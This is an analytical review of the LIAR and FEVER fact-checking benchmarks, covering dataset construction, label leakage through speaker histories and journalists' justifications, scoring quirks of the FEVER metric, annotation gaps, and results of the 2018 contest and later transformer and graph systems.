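*Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) describes LIAR, a dataset of 12,836 statements averaging about 18 words. They come from PolitiFact's public data interface and date mainly from 2007 to 2016. PolitiFact rated 1,050 of them Pants on Fire, 2,511 False, 2,108 Barely True (its earlier name for Mostly False), 2,638 Half True, 2,466 Mostly True and 2,063 True. Wang recorded each statement's topic and occasion, and the speaker's name, job, home state, party and past ratings. A fixed split assigns 10,269 statements to training, 1,284 to validation (choosing a model's settings) and 1,283 to the final test.

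Wang's classifiers did not use the journalists' evidence. In one example, Donald Trump says that gross domestic product was below zero in the last quarter and adds, "Who ever heard of this? Its never below zero." PolitiFact rated this Pants on Fire because official figures showed growth below zero 42 times in 68 years. The statement doesn't contain that number, so a classifier has to guess the rating from the phrasing and the speaker.

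To check the ratings, Wang read a random sample of PolitiFact's analyses and compared his own judgement with the reporters'. Agreement was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This shows that the analyses convince a reader, but not that a second newsroom would have chosen the same ratings starting from the bare statement.

Some entries in LIAR, such as "On redistricting", make no claim that anyone could check. They probably come from PolitiFact's ratings of whether politicians have changed their positions. Wang converted "full flop" to False, "half flip" to Half True and "no flip" to True. *To trust a LIAR* (Mifsud, Layfield and colleagues, 2021) removed 207 unsuitable entries, including many of this kind, some test data and some statements in Spanish.

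### Wang's hybrid network

Wang tested how well wording alone predicts the rating and whether adding data about the speaker improves the prediction. His main model was a convolutional neural network, which detects short patterns of words.

The network first replaces each word with 300 numbers that an earlier program learned from Google News, so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. Pattern detectors called filters then slide along the sentence. A filter of width three covers three neighbouring words at a time and outputs a high number when they fit the pattern it has learned. The text-only network has 128 filters for each of three widths (two, three and four words). A step called max-pooling keeps only the highest output of each filter, which reduces the sentence to 384 numbers, one for the strongest match to each pattern.

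The hybrid version adds a second branch for the speaker data. Each value, such as "Republican" or "Florida", starts as a list of random numbers. A convolutional layer detects combinations of values, and max-pooling again keeps the strongest responses. These go through a bidirectional LSTM, a network that processes a sequence in both directions while retaining information from earlier steps. The network then joins the outputs of the two branches, and a final layer converts them into a probability for each of the six ratings, the highest of which determines the verdict.

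### A gain of five statements

Wang's results, as percentages of correct ratings, were as follows:

| Model | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest rating | 20.4 | 20.8 |
| Support vector machine | 25.8 | 25.5 |
| Logistic regression | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 22.3 | 23.3 |
| Convolutional network, text only | 26.0 | 27.0 |
| Hybrid: text and topic | 26.3 | 23.5 |
| Hybrid: text and speaker's name | 27.7 | 24.8 |
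| Hybrid: text and job | 27.0 | 25.8 |
| Hybrid: text and home state | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| Hybrid: text and party | 25.9 | 24.8 |
| Hybrid: text and occasion | 25.1 | 24.3 |
| Hybrid: text and past ratings | 24.6 | 24.1 |
| Hybrid: text and all of these | 24.7 | 27.4 |

The text-only network classified about 80 more test statements correctly than always guessing the most common label would, so wording carries some information. Adding all the speaker data raised accuracy from 27.0% to 27.4%, or about five statements. With 1,283 test statements, the standard error of a score near 27% is about 1.2 points, so chance could easily produce a gain three times as large. On the validation set, the same addition lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Adding any one kind of speaker data alone also lowered test accuracy. If Wang had picked the version with the best validation score, as is normal, he would have chosen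 text with the speaker's name, which scored only 24.8% on the test.

Wang nevertheless concluded that combining text with this data brings "significant improvements". The paper's only significance test compares the text-only network with the support vector machine, and even that result is hard to believe. The two models' scores differ by 19 statements. That difference could give the reported p < 0.0001 only if one model was right and the other wrong on no more than about 24 statements, which is very unlikely for two such different classifiers.

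### Mitt Romney's record

Later systems scored much higher by using the speaker's past ratings, which Wang called the "credit history". This history consists of counts of how often PolitiFact has given the speaker each rating except True. Mitt Romney's lists 19 statements rated Pants on Fire, 32 False, 34 Barely True, 58 Half True and 33 Mostly True.

These counts include the statement the system has to judge. For Romney, one statement out of 176 hardly matters. But if PolitiFact has rated a county official only once, the official's record is {0, 1, 0, 0, 0} if the rating was False and all zeros if it was True, so the record reveals the label. LIAR has 3,341 speakers, with fewer than four statements each on average, so short records must be common. Wang therefore told users to subtract the current label before using the counts, which leaves the official with all zeros in both cases.

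Subtraction does not completely remove the leak. Romney's record becomes {19, 31, 34, 58, 33} for a False statement and {19, 32, 34, 57, 33} for a Half True one. A flexible model trained on enough of his statements could learn that the correct label is the one whose count is one lower than usual. If the counts are totals for a speaker's whole career, as Mifsud and colleagues describe them, they also include later ratings. A cleaner method would count only the ratings PolitiFact published before the speaker made the statement.

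All this is easy to overlook because Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing datasets, lists the counts from the speaker's credit history as ordinary columns beside the statement. In *Fake News Detection Through Multi-Perspective Speaker Profiles*, Long, Lu and colleagues (2017) added these counts to an LSTM and raised its test accuracy from 24.5% to 36.8%. Their best model used all the speaker data and reached 41.5%, but none of their models exceeded 27.9% without the credit history. Kirilin and Strube (2018), in *Speaker2Credit*, published longer records that include the missing True count. Mifsud and colleagues gave a small network only the speaker's counts, without the statement, and it scored 44.6%. Adding the output of a transformer that had processed the statement raised this to about 48%.

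Neither Long and colleagues nor Mifsud and colleagues mention subtracting the current statement's label from the speaker's credit history. In Wang's experiments, the credit history did not help. Leakage is the most likely reason for the difference, although Wang's network may have made poor use of the counts. The published scores are not enough to determine how much of the 44.6% is due to leakage.

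The rest comes from knowing how PolitiFact usually rates a speaker. A program that answered "half true" to everything Romney said would be right about 58 of his 176 counted statements, or 33%, without reading any of them. (The true figure is somewhat lower because the record omits his True statements.)

Mifsud and colleagues showed that models with access to the counts depend little on the words of a statement. When they shuffled the training statements so that each rating and record appeared with someone else's words, the text-only transformers scored between 20% and 21%, about the level of the majority guess, but the combined models lost only one to four points. They also tested the counts-only network on 226 exceptions, which were true statements by speakers with mostly false records and false statements by speakers with mostly true ones. It rated two correctly. Any model that relies on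 records must fail on statements chosen this way, so the result is little evidence of how often the network errs in general. But these are the cases in which readers learn something from a fact-check that they would not have guessed from the speaker's reputation.

A speaker's record is also a poor measure of honesty, because PolitiFact does not choose statements at random. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) reports that PolitiFact's selection criteria include whether a statement might mislead and whether a typical reader would question it. Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, point out that a politician may make many uncontroversial true statements that PolitiFact never checks. The counts used to train a model therefore reflect which of a speaker's statements attracted attention. They are also unavailable when a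 new or anonymous account makes a claim.

### Six years of text-only models

Language models improved greatly after 2017, but six-way accuracy from the statement alone barely changed. Mifsud and colleagues' three transformers scored between 27.3% and 28.2%. The best result in Pelrine and colleagues' experiments was 29.9%, from a fine-tuned transformer, DeBERTa, while GPT-4, which they did not train on LIAR, scored 28.1%. A higher figure of 34.5% also appears in the literature, but its origin is unclear. Mifsud and colleagues credit it to a 2019 paper by Liu and colleagues, while *Evaluation of Fake News Detection with Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models* (Whitehouse, Weyde and colleagues, 2022) credits it to a 2020 paper by Chernyavskiy and Ilvovsky. Pelrine and colleagues give 29.4% as the best comparable earlier result.

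Whitehouse and colleagues tested whether transformers do better with facts from a knowledge base such as Wikidata, a public database about people, places and things. Their best model averaged 29.0% accuracy over five runs, compared with 26.4% for plain BERT. The facts were probably not responsible, because an add-on trained on grammar helped a larger transformer almost as much as one trained on facts. The larger transformer scored 27.4% by itself, 28.5% with the grammar add-on and 28.6% with the fact add-on.

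Some of what these models learn is unrelated to whether a statement is true. Mifsud and colleagues' models correctly rated "One out of every four homeless people on our streets is a veteran" as True. They gave the same rating when "is a veteran" became "is not a veteran", and even when it became "is not homeless". Pelrine and colleagues found test statements that nearly repeat training statements, such as two versions of a claim about doubling clean energy. A model can rate these correctly by memorizing the earlier rating.

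*Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection* (Hasan, Roy and Nafis, 2025) tested nine older methods, and none exceeded 26.2% on the six ratings. One had memorised the training data, getting 99.9% of the training statements right but only 24.9% of the test statements. The paper concluded that text-only models had hit a ceiling. Results from nine older methods are not enough to establish that, but the transformer results are consistent with it.

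Many papers report much higher accuracy because they merge the six ratings into two. Usually Half True, Mostly True and True count as true, and the other three count as false. A program that always answers "true" then gets 56.7% of the test statements right. Text-only models typically score between 60% and 67%, so even the best of them beats that by only about ten points. *A Decision-Based Heterogenous Graph Attention Network for Multi-Class Fake News Detection* (Lakzaei, Haghir Chehreghani and Bagheri, 2025) lists twelve earlier methods tested on LIAR, seven of which used two labels. Papers still merge the ratings, and some also use the speaker counts, as *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) does.

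### Adding the journalist's reasons

Alhindi, Petridis and Muresan (2018), in *Where is your Evidence*, extended LIAR into LIAR-PLUS by adding the journalist's justification for each rating. They extracted the summary at the end of each PolitiFact article, usually under the heading "Our ruling", or the last five sentences if there was no summary. They removed the sentence stating the verdict, along with related words. Adding the justification raised a logistic regression classifier's F1 on the test set from 0.25 to 0.37 for six-way classification and from 0.61 to 0.67 for two-way classification.

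The justification helps, but it is available only after a journalist has finished checking the claim. Vlachos and Riedel had left such analyses out of their dataset to avoid leakage, and removing one sentence doesn't prevent it. Alhindi and colleagues print an example justification with the words "contains an element of truth but ignores critical facts", which is PolitiFact's definition of Mostly False, the statement's correct label. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) reports the same kind of leakage in another PolitiFact dataset, where the evidence may contain the label or its definition. In *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024), a program that detects text from fact-checking articles flagged 98.5% of the LIAR-PLUS justifications.

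| What the system used | Six-way test result |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always "half true") | 20.8% (Wang) |
| Statement | 27.0% (Wang) to 29.9% (Pelrine and colleagues) |
| Statement, party, job and location | 27.9% (Long and colleagues) |
| Speaker's counts only | 44.6% (Mifsud and colleagues) |
| Statement and speaker's counts | about 48% (Mifsud and colleagues) |
| Statement and journalist's justification | F1 of 0.37 (Alhindi and colleagues) |

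Two later versions of LIAR-PLUS have similar names. LIAR++, from *Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations* (2023), drops the entries whose justification was only the last five sentences. It also restores the sentences that state the verdict, because it is meant for training programs that write explanations. *Beware of deception* (2023) introduces LIAR-PLUS-PLUS, which shortens each justification to one or two sentences, and uses it with only three labels.

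LIAR-RAW instead gives the system separate pieces of evidence for each claim. In *Entailed Opinion Matters* (2025), a language model uses this evidence to write arguments for and against the claim, and a smaller transformer then predicts the rating. Without the arguments, the smaller model's macro-F1 fell by 55.56%.

### What the six ratings can support

PolitiFact's six ratings carry information about degrees of truth. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used a language model to estimate how misleading claims rated by PolitiFact were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rose in the expected order, from 0.66 for True to 0.76 for Mostly True, 0.87 for Mostly False and 0.92 for False. Pelrine and colleagues also found that a transformer trained on all six ratings separated true from false slightly better than one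 trained on two labels (64.7% compared with 63.5%), a difference of only about 15 statements.

It is much less clear that neighbouring ratings are distinct enough to score a system on. PolitiFact's editors decide by majority, so some statements presumably missed a neighbouring rating by one vote. Jacobson's check of Trump's 401(k) claim ended in a rating of Mostly False, but an editor who gave more weight to the gap between $30,000 and $9,454 might have argued for False. LIAR has only one rating per statement, so nobody can use it to estimate how often a second panel would have disagreed. Pelrine and colleagues suggest inconsistent labelling as one possible reason for the low six-way scores and call for the labels to be validated further.

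The six ratings also mix two judgements, since PolitiFact gives Pants on Fire to claims that are both false and ridiculous. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* therefore treats Pants on Fire as a kind of False. Plain accuracy counts every mistake equally, so a system is penalised as much for calling a Half True statement Mostly True as for calling a Pants on Fire statement True. Scoring on an ordered scale, as Vlachos and Riedel had proposed, would avoid this.

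The balance of ratings depends heavily on which statements PolitiFact chooses to check. In LIAR, 44% of statements have one of the three lowest ratings. In LIAR-New, a test set that Pelrine and colleagues built from 1,957 statements from October 2021 to November 2022, the share is 85%, and only 48 statements (2.5%) are rated True. Public speech can hardly have changed that much in a few years, so PolitiFact's choices presumably explain most of the difference. A system tuned to LIAR's balance would label far too many of the newer statements true. With the ratings merged into two labels, true and false, a system that called every statement false would be 85% accurate on LIAR-New.

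LIAR-New also records whether each statement contains enough context to be judged. Three annotators classed 927 statements as possible to judge, 581 as hard and 449 as impossible, for example because the statement refers to "the senator" without a name. This judgement is difficult, and two annotators disagreed on 72 of 200 statements in an earlier round with only two categories. GPT-4 did worse as context became scarcer, as one would expect, but a transformer trained on LIAR did better, which suggests that it relied on patterns in PolitiFact's data that have little to do with whether a statement is true.

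### The case for LIAR

LIAR consists of real statements, whereas annotators wrote FEVER's claims for an experiment, and many of FEVER's verdicts could be predicted from the wording of the claims. LIAR also lacks the obvious clues found in some fake news datasets. Whitehouse and colleagues also tested their models on posts about COVID-19, where every model scored at least 97%. But 95.3% of the real posts contained a web link, compared with 42.3% of the fake ones, so a model could classify most posts correctly by checking for links. In LIAR, true and false statements are almost the same length and use similar kinds of words. Its low scores are therefore a fairer measure of how much style reveals about truth in political speech.

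LIAR is also large, free and familiar, and researchers still use it for questions other than fact-checking. *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026), for example, uses LIAR statements to study how judgements change as they pass through a chain of language models. A graded scale and a varied supply of political statements may be enough for that purpose. LIAR is much less suitable for testing fact-checking, because a system can raise its score by learning PolitiFact's habits and cannot show that it can check a claim.

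## Retrieving evidence and judging a claim against it: how FEVER works

Unlike LIAR, FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) requires a system to give evidence for its verdict. The system receives a single sentence, searches Wikipedia for sentences that support or refute it, and returns them with its verdict. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, set out to build a dataset large enough to train such systems. PolitiFact's articles name their sources, but not in a form that a program can easily use, so Thorne and colleagues started from the evidence and hired people who wrote 185,445 claims about it.

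### Writing the claims

The source sentences came from the introductory sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages in June 2017. An annotator saw one randomly chosen sentence and wrote short factual claims from it, each about a single property of the page's subject. Annotators also saw a "dictionary" containing the first sentence of each page that the source sentence linked to. The dictionary was a compromise between having them only paraphrase the sentence, which would have made claims trivial to verify, and letting them draw freely on general knowledge, which might have made claims impossible to verify on Wikipedia. For example, an annotator used a sentence about India's neighbours and the dictionary entry for China to write that India shares a land border with the world's most populous country.

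The same annotator then altered, or "mutated", each claim in up to six ways, which the guidelines illustrate with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK." The last column below shows the share of each type that annotators in the next stage rejected as vague or ambiguous. These figures come from *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims* (Thorne, 2022), the doctoral thesis of FEVER's lead author.

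| Mutation | Example | Rejected as vague or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| None (original claim) | Barack Obama toured the UK. | 1.6% |
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. | 3.7% |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before. | 5.9% |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France. | 4.9% |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. | 12.4% |
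| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London. | 4.9% |
| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU. | 6.5% |

Dissimilar substitutions often produced nonsense, such as a claim about articulated trucks with "cat" in place of "truck". When negating claims in trials, most annotators struggled to do more than insert "not", so the designers made the software highlight any mutation that contained the word. Some of the workarounds are stilted, such as the FEVER claim that Labor Day is "incapable of" honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity.

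### Labelling them

A mutation does not determine a claim's label. Swapping one country for another in a claim about Obama's travels, for instance, produced a second true statement, because Obama has also visited France. Thorne and colleagues therefore had annotators label the claims in a separate stage, knowing which page a claim came from but not which sentence.

These annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or not enough information. For the first two labels, they also had to select the sentences that justified their choice. They saw the introductions of the main page and of the pages linked from it, and could add any other Wikipedia page. The selected sentences had to give, on their own, a strong reason to believe the claim was true or false. Thorne and colleagues advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim.

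Some claims can be judged only by combining evidence from several sentences. Verifying "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA" requires a sentence from the page on the riots, which places them in Los Angeles County, and another from the page on Los Angeles County, which identifies it as the most populous county in the country. Together they form one evidence set, the smallest group of sentences sufficient to judge the claim. About 17% of claims required combining sentences, and about 12% drew on more than one page. A claim can also have several alternative evidence sets.

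The hardest decisions were about what a sentence rules out. Under the guidelines, Wikipedia's description of Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", though many readers would think it does. People can hold two citizenships, so the label should be not enough information unless there is a more explicit sentence, such as one stating that she had been denied Canadian citizenship. Similarly, an article that calls someone an actor does not refute the claim that they are a lawyer. However, a different place of birth does refute a claim about where someone was born, because a person can have only one.

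Annotators did not always apply this standard. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on claims from FEVER and its successor, FEVER 2.0. One claim called *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a horror film. The annotators had treated a sentence describing it as science fiction as a refutation, but the model answered that there was not enough information. The benchmark counts the model's answer as an error, although a film can be both horror and science fiction.

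To measure consistency, Thorne and colleagues had five annotators label each of 7,506 claims. Agreement was 0.684 on Fleiss' kappa, which works like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two annotators. That is close to the 0.70 reported for an inference dataset whose annotators did not have to find the evidence themselves. They also checked 227 examples and judged 91.2% of them correct. Only four had the wrong label. The more common error was a correct label that the selected sentences did not fully justify.

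Later benchmarks have similar problems. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, not including FEVER, and found 9.1% ambiguous and 6.7% mislabelled. Correcting or removing these examples moved one specialised model from second to fifth among the nine they ranked.

### One claim through the baseline

Thorne and colleagues published a simple baseline system along with the data. It works in three steps, which the Rodney King claim can illustrate.

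The system first retrieves documents by using TF-IDF to compare the claim with every page in the collection, counting pairs of neighbouring words as well as single words. It keeps the five closest pages. The page on the riots has a good chance of being included because it shares the name "Rodney King" with the claim. The page on Los Angeles County is harder to find because the claim doesn't mention Los Angeles, and pages about the most populous counties in other states use much the same words. A person would read the riots page, learn which county it was and look that up, but the baseline searches only once.

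Next, the system ranks the sentences on those five pages by the same kind of word overlap and keeps the top five. Both necessary sentences have to be among them.

Finally, it joins the five sentences into one passage and gives the passage and the claim to an inference model. The better of the two models tested was a decomposable attention network, then among the strongest on a standard inference test. For each word in the claim, the network finds the related words in the evidence, and vice versa. It compares the matched words, adds up the comparisons and uses the totals to choose one of the three labels.

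This method largely ignores word order, which can matter a lot. In an example from Thorne's thesis, the claim is that Phillip D'Antoni directed the film *Bullitt*. According to the evidence, Peter Yates directed it and D'Antoni produced it. Nearly every word of the claim has a close match in the evidence, yet the evidence refutes the claim.

### Inventing examples of missing evidence

The inference model is trained on claims paired with evidence, but annotators selected no sentences for claims labelled "not enough information", so Thorne and colleagues had to supply some. In one method, they paired each of these claims with a random sentence from Wikipedia. In the other, they used a sentence from the page that the retrieval step ranked closest to the claim.

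| Accuracy on the development set | Random sentence | Sentence from the closest page |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, given the annotators' evidence | 88.0% | 80.8% |
| Labels, given retrieved evidence | 50.4% | 52.1% |
| Labels and evidence both required | 23.5% | 32.6% |

Random sentences look better in the first row because they make the task too easy. They are almost never about the same subject as the claim, so the model can learn to answer "not enough information" whenever the subjects differ. In real use, the retrieval step returns sentences that are on the right subject but may not be enough to judge the claim. When they aren't enough, a model trained on random sentences tends to label the claim supported or refuted anyway.

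The two methods differ by less than two points in the second row but by nine in the third. This is probably because a model that gives definite verdicts too readily labels some claims correctly even when the system failed to find their evidence, and those labels count in the second row but not the third. The same model mislabels claims that really lack evidence, which lowers its score in both rows.

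Thorne's thesis repeats the comparison with newer retrieval methods and with RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. Random sentences again did better when the model received the annotators' evidence (94.9% against 88.5%) and worse in the full system (55.0% against 59.3%). Training on retrieved sentences for all three labels, instead of the annotators' selections, raised the full system's score to 71.8%, apparently because the training evidence was then as imperfect as the evidence the model would receive in use.

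### The FEVER score and the losses behind it

The third row of that table is the FEVER score. A claim earns a point if the system chooses the correct label and, when that label is supported or refuted, also returns at least one complete evidence set:

FEVER score = (correct "not enough information" labels + correct "supported" or "refuted" labels with a complete evidence set) / all claims

A system that labels the Rodney King claim "supported" but returns only the sentence about the riots gets no credit. The scorer checks at most five sentences per claim. It does not penalise irrelevant ones, because the annotators may have missed valid evidence.

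The score makes it possible to work out how much each step loses. A third of the development claims have the label "not enough information" and need no evidence. The retrieved documents contain a complete evidence set for 55.30% of the others. After sentence selection, the figure is 44.22%. Even a perfect inference model could therefore score no more than

(1 + 2 × 0.4422) / 3 = 62.8%

| Stage | Claims needing evidence that still have a complete set | Highest possible FEVER score |
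|---|---|---|
| Whole of Wikipedia | 100% | 100% |
| Five documents | 55.3% | 70.2% |
| Five sentences | 44.2% | 62.8% |
| Actual result with the inference model | – | 32.6% |

Most of the loss occurs at the first step, document retrieval. Sentence selection keeps four-fifths of the evidence that reaches it. Retrieving 100 documents instead of five would raise coverage to 86.6%, but sentence selection would then have to pick five sentences from twenty times as many pages. Although sentence selection discards some needed evidence, it also removes text that would lower the inference model's accuracy. When Thorne and colleagues skipped this step and gave the model all the text from the five pages, its label accuracy fell from 52.1% to 41.6%.

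The inference model's ordinary error rate doesn't fully explain the last drop in the table. With the annotators' evidence, the model chose the right label for 80.8% of claims. If it had done as well with retrieved evidence, the full system would have scored about 51% (0.808 × 62.8), not 32.6%. Multiplying the success rates of the separate steps overestimates the full system's accuracy here because poor retrieval also makes the next step less accurate. Only about one in ten of the sentences returned on the test set matched the annotators' evidence, so the model usually had to find the useful sentence among several distracting ones.

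On the test set, the baseline chose the right label for 50.91% of claims, but its FEVER score was 31.87%. The 19-point gap comes from about 1,900 of the 9,999 test claims, which the system labeled correctly without a complete set of the annotators' evidence.

### A program that always abstains

The test set contains equal numbers of the three labels, and "not enough information" requires no evidence. A program that gave this answer to every claim would therefore score 33.3%, more than the published baseline.

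*FEVER* mentions that random guessing would score about 33% if evidence were ignored, but it does not compare the baseline with always answering "not enough info". The paper on the contest that followed, *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), reports that this strategy scores 33.33%. The baseline scored 27.45% on the contest's larger test set. Of the 23 teams that entered, 19 beat the baseline, but only 15 beat always answering "not enough info".

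The baseline still found complete evidence for nearly half of the claims that needed it, which a program that always abstains cannot do. But the FEVER score combines two abilities in one number: verifying claims with evidence and abstaining when evidence is lacking. A system that never abstains could also score 33.3% by answering half of the supported and refuted claims correctly, with evidence, and it would be far more useful to a fact-checker than one that always abstains. A FEVER score is therefore hard to interpret without separate results for each label, and the natural floor for comparison is 33.3% rather than zero.

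FEVEROUS, the 2021 successor that added tables, requires evidence for every label, so systems can no longer earn a third of the score without it. It still combines verdict and evidence in one score, which can hide which of the two has improved. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, Chen and Li (2026) replaced the evidence from one FEVEROUS system with evidence from a better one. The joint score rose by 9.6 points, but label accuracy rose by only 2.0. When they kept the old verdicts and changed only the submitted evidence, the score still rose by 7.9 points, most of the original gain.

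### Evidence the annotators missed

Thorne and colleagues manually examined 961 of the baseline's errors on the test set. The system had found no correct evidence in 58.27% of them, and had found suitable evidence but misjudged it in 13.84%. This agrees with the calculation above, in which retrieval accounts for the largest loss.

In 21.85% of the errors, however, the system had found valid evidence that the annotators had missed. If the sample is representative and the system's label was right in all these cases, crediting this evidence would have added about 15 points to its score of 31.87%. Some of those labels were presumably wrong, so the true correction must be smaller, but it could still exceed the differences between many competing systems.

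Annotators were asked to work quickly and predictably missed some evidence. Thorne and colleagues gave 1% of the claims to expert "super-annotators", who had no suggested time limit and were told to find every relevant sentence in Wikipedia. Judged against the super-annotators' selections, 95.42% of the sentences the ordinary annotators chose were relevant (precision), but they found only 72.36% of the relevant sentences (recall).

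In some cases, missing evidence does less harm than the recall figure suggests. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", a super-annotator selected 34 sentences, mostly entries in a list of his films. An ordinary annotator who chose one clear sentence would have very low recall, but a system could still get credit for returning that sentence. According to Thorne's thesis, most claims in this check had perfect recall, and a small number with very low recall pulled the average down.

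Missing evidence is a more serious problem when it changes the label. A claim was supposed to be labelled "not enough information" only if no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle it, which nobody can establish in three minutes. In practice the label means that one annotator did not find an answer. Ordinary annotators found evidence that even the super-annotators had missed for about 200 of the 2,079 claims in the check, and the super-annotators had labelled most of those claims "not enough information".

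After the contest, volunteers reviewed evidence that the competing systems had returned. In the first 618 claims, they found 308 new evidence sets for claims already labelled supported or refuted, and 87 claims whose label should change from "not enough information" to supported or refuted. Some of the systems' apparent errors were therefore correct answers. These figures can't be used to estimate an error rate for the whole dataset, because the reviewers prioritised claims that many systems had got wrong.

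Pavlíček and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter language model on 100 FEVER claims, using a search of the full Wikipedia collection that returned up to eight short passages per claim. The search found complete evidence for 54 of the 66 claims that needed it (82%), compared with 44% for the 2018 baseline, which retrieved five sentences per claim. The model judged 56 of those 66 claims correctly. It got only 6 of the 34 claims labelled "not enough information" right, and judged nearly all the others supported or refuted.

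When the same model could search only a small store of 46 annotated passages, it got 24 of the 34 right. The small store held nothing on the subject of many of these claims, which made abstaining easy, as with the random sentences in the baseline's training. In the full collection, the model found related text and tended to give a verdict based on it. It may have been overconfident, or it may have found evidence that the annotators missed. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check the extra verdicts, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

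Incomplete annotation also affects training. A retrieval model learns partly from passages marked as irrelevant, and if some of those are really evidence, it learns to reject passages it should retrieve. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) describes using language models to look for such mistakes in retrieval datasets, and one of its examples comes from FEVER.

### Do invented claims test fact-checking?

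The most common objection to FEVER is that annotators wrote its claims from Wikipedia instead of collecting claims people had actually made. So for most claims, Wikipedia contains a sentence that settles the matter, often in similar words. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) reports that 69% of the words in supported claims and 59% of those in refuted claims also appear in the evidence. This overlap makes keyword search look more effective than it would on a rumour in someone's own words. *CFEVER* (2024), which introduces a similar Chinese dataset, repeats an earlier criticism that 87% of FEVER claims need only one Wikipedia page, whereas real misinformation may draw on several articles.

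The labelling rules also removed much of what makes political claims hard to check. Annotators could discard claims containing words such as "many", "popular" or "famous" because the words' meaning was too uncertain. They might well have discarded a claim about "the typical 401(k)" too, though working out what "typical" meant was a large part of Jacobson's job.

Thorne and colleagues reply that FEVER was never meant to measure truth. They chose the labels "supported" and "refuted" over "true" and "false" because Wikipedia is only one possible source. Thorne's thesis says the aim was to assess how a claim relates to evidence, not to build a "truth-teller machine". Inventing claims also had a practical advantage. As *FEVEROUS* explains, it avoids the work of collecting evidence for real ones, and a dataset of this size would hardly have been possible otherwise.

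This is a good defence of the labels. Two people who disagree about whether Wikipedia is reliable can still agree that a sentence in it contradicts a claim, and a program can be scored on the same question. The argument is weaker as a defence of the claims, because the difficulty of relating a claim to a source depends on how the claim is worded and where the evidence is. A system that does well on nine-word sentences about one property of a famous person may fail when it has to choose between sources, compare dates or do arithmetic. Thorne accepts this in the thesis and says that political or scientific use would require more data and probably new methods.

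FEVER tests whether a system can find a passage that justifies its verdict, which LIAR could not test. But a system that gives the correct label and a correct passage may not have used the passage, because the wording of some claims is enough to predict the label.

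## How systems improved on FEVER and which shortcuts they learned

In July 2018, 23 teams competed on 19,998 hidden FEVER claims. The winner, UNC-NLP from the University of North Carolina, had a FEVER score of 64.21%, compared with 27.45% for the baseline. The best systems have since reached nearly 78%. Better retrieval and classifiers both contributed, but a model can also do well on FEVER by learning how the annotators worded false claims.

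### The 2018 contest

The baseline looked for pages that shared words with the claim. The leading teams looked for names instead, which suits FEVER because most claims name their subject and the evidence is usually on that subject's page. As Thorne and colleagues describe, UNC-NLP matched keywords in the claim with page titles and ranked the candidates partly by page views. Athene, a team from Darmstadt, sent the claim's noun phrases to Wikipedia's search engine. A team from University College London (UCL) looked for page titles in the claim and ranked them by features such as capitalisation.

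*A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020) compares the results of each step. The highest score possible with the retrieved pages rose from 70.2% for the baseline to 92.4% for UNC-NLP and 93.6% for Athene, which kept seven pages.

UNC-NLP and Athene selected sentences with neural networks trained on pairs of a claim and a sentence, with the annotators' evidence as positive examples and other sentences as negative ones. UNC-NLP then joined the selected sentences into one text for its inference network, while UCL judged each selected sentence separately and trained a small network to merge the judgements.

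| Team | Evidence precision | Claims with complete evidence | Label accuracy | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC-NLP | 42.3% | 70.9% | 68.2% | 64.2% |
| UCL | 22.2% | 82.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% |
| Athene | 23.6% | 85.2% | 65.5% | 61.6% |
| Papelo | 92.2% | 50.0% | 61.1% | 57.4% |
| Baseline | 11.3% | 47.9% | 48.8% | 27.5% |

UNC-NLP won the contest even though UCL and Athene found complete evidence for more claims. It returned fewer irrelevant sentences, which probably made classification easier. Its inference network also received the scores from sentence selection and information about related words, such as antonyms, so the contest results aren't enough to tell which of these choices mattered most.

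### Transformers, graphs and proofs

After the contest, researchers replaced these networks with BERT and similar transformers. Soleimani, Monz and Worring used BERT both to select evidence sentences and to reach the verdict. Their system compared the claim with each selected sentence separately. The verdict was "not enough information" by default, and one supporting sentence was enough to change it to "supported". Its FEVER score was 69.66%.

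A system that judges sentences one at a time should fail on the Rodney King claim, since neither of the two necessary sentences supports it alone. Graph models try to solve this problem. GEAR treats each evidence sentence as a node, which starts as a list of numbers from BERT. Each node then updates its numbers with a weighted mix of the other nodes' numbers, so the fact that Los Angeles County is the most populous can reach the node for the riots. A final layer combines the nodes and chooses a verdict. KGAT also compares individual words when it sets the weights. DREAM builds its graph from verbs and the phrases that say who did what, and where, rather than from whole sentences.

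These designs added little to the plain BERT system's score of 69.66%. GEAR scored 67.10%, KGAT 70.38% and DREAM 70.60%. Bekoulis and colleagues conclude that the main benefit came from the pretrained language models, which all four systems used. Only about 17% of FEVER claims need more than one sentence of evidence, which limits how much a better way of combining sentences can raise the average score.

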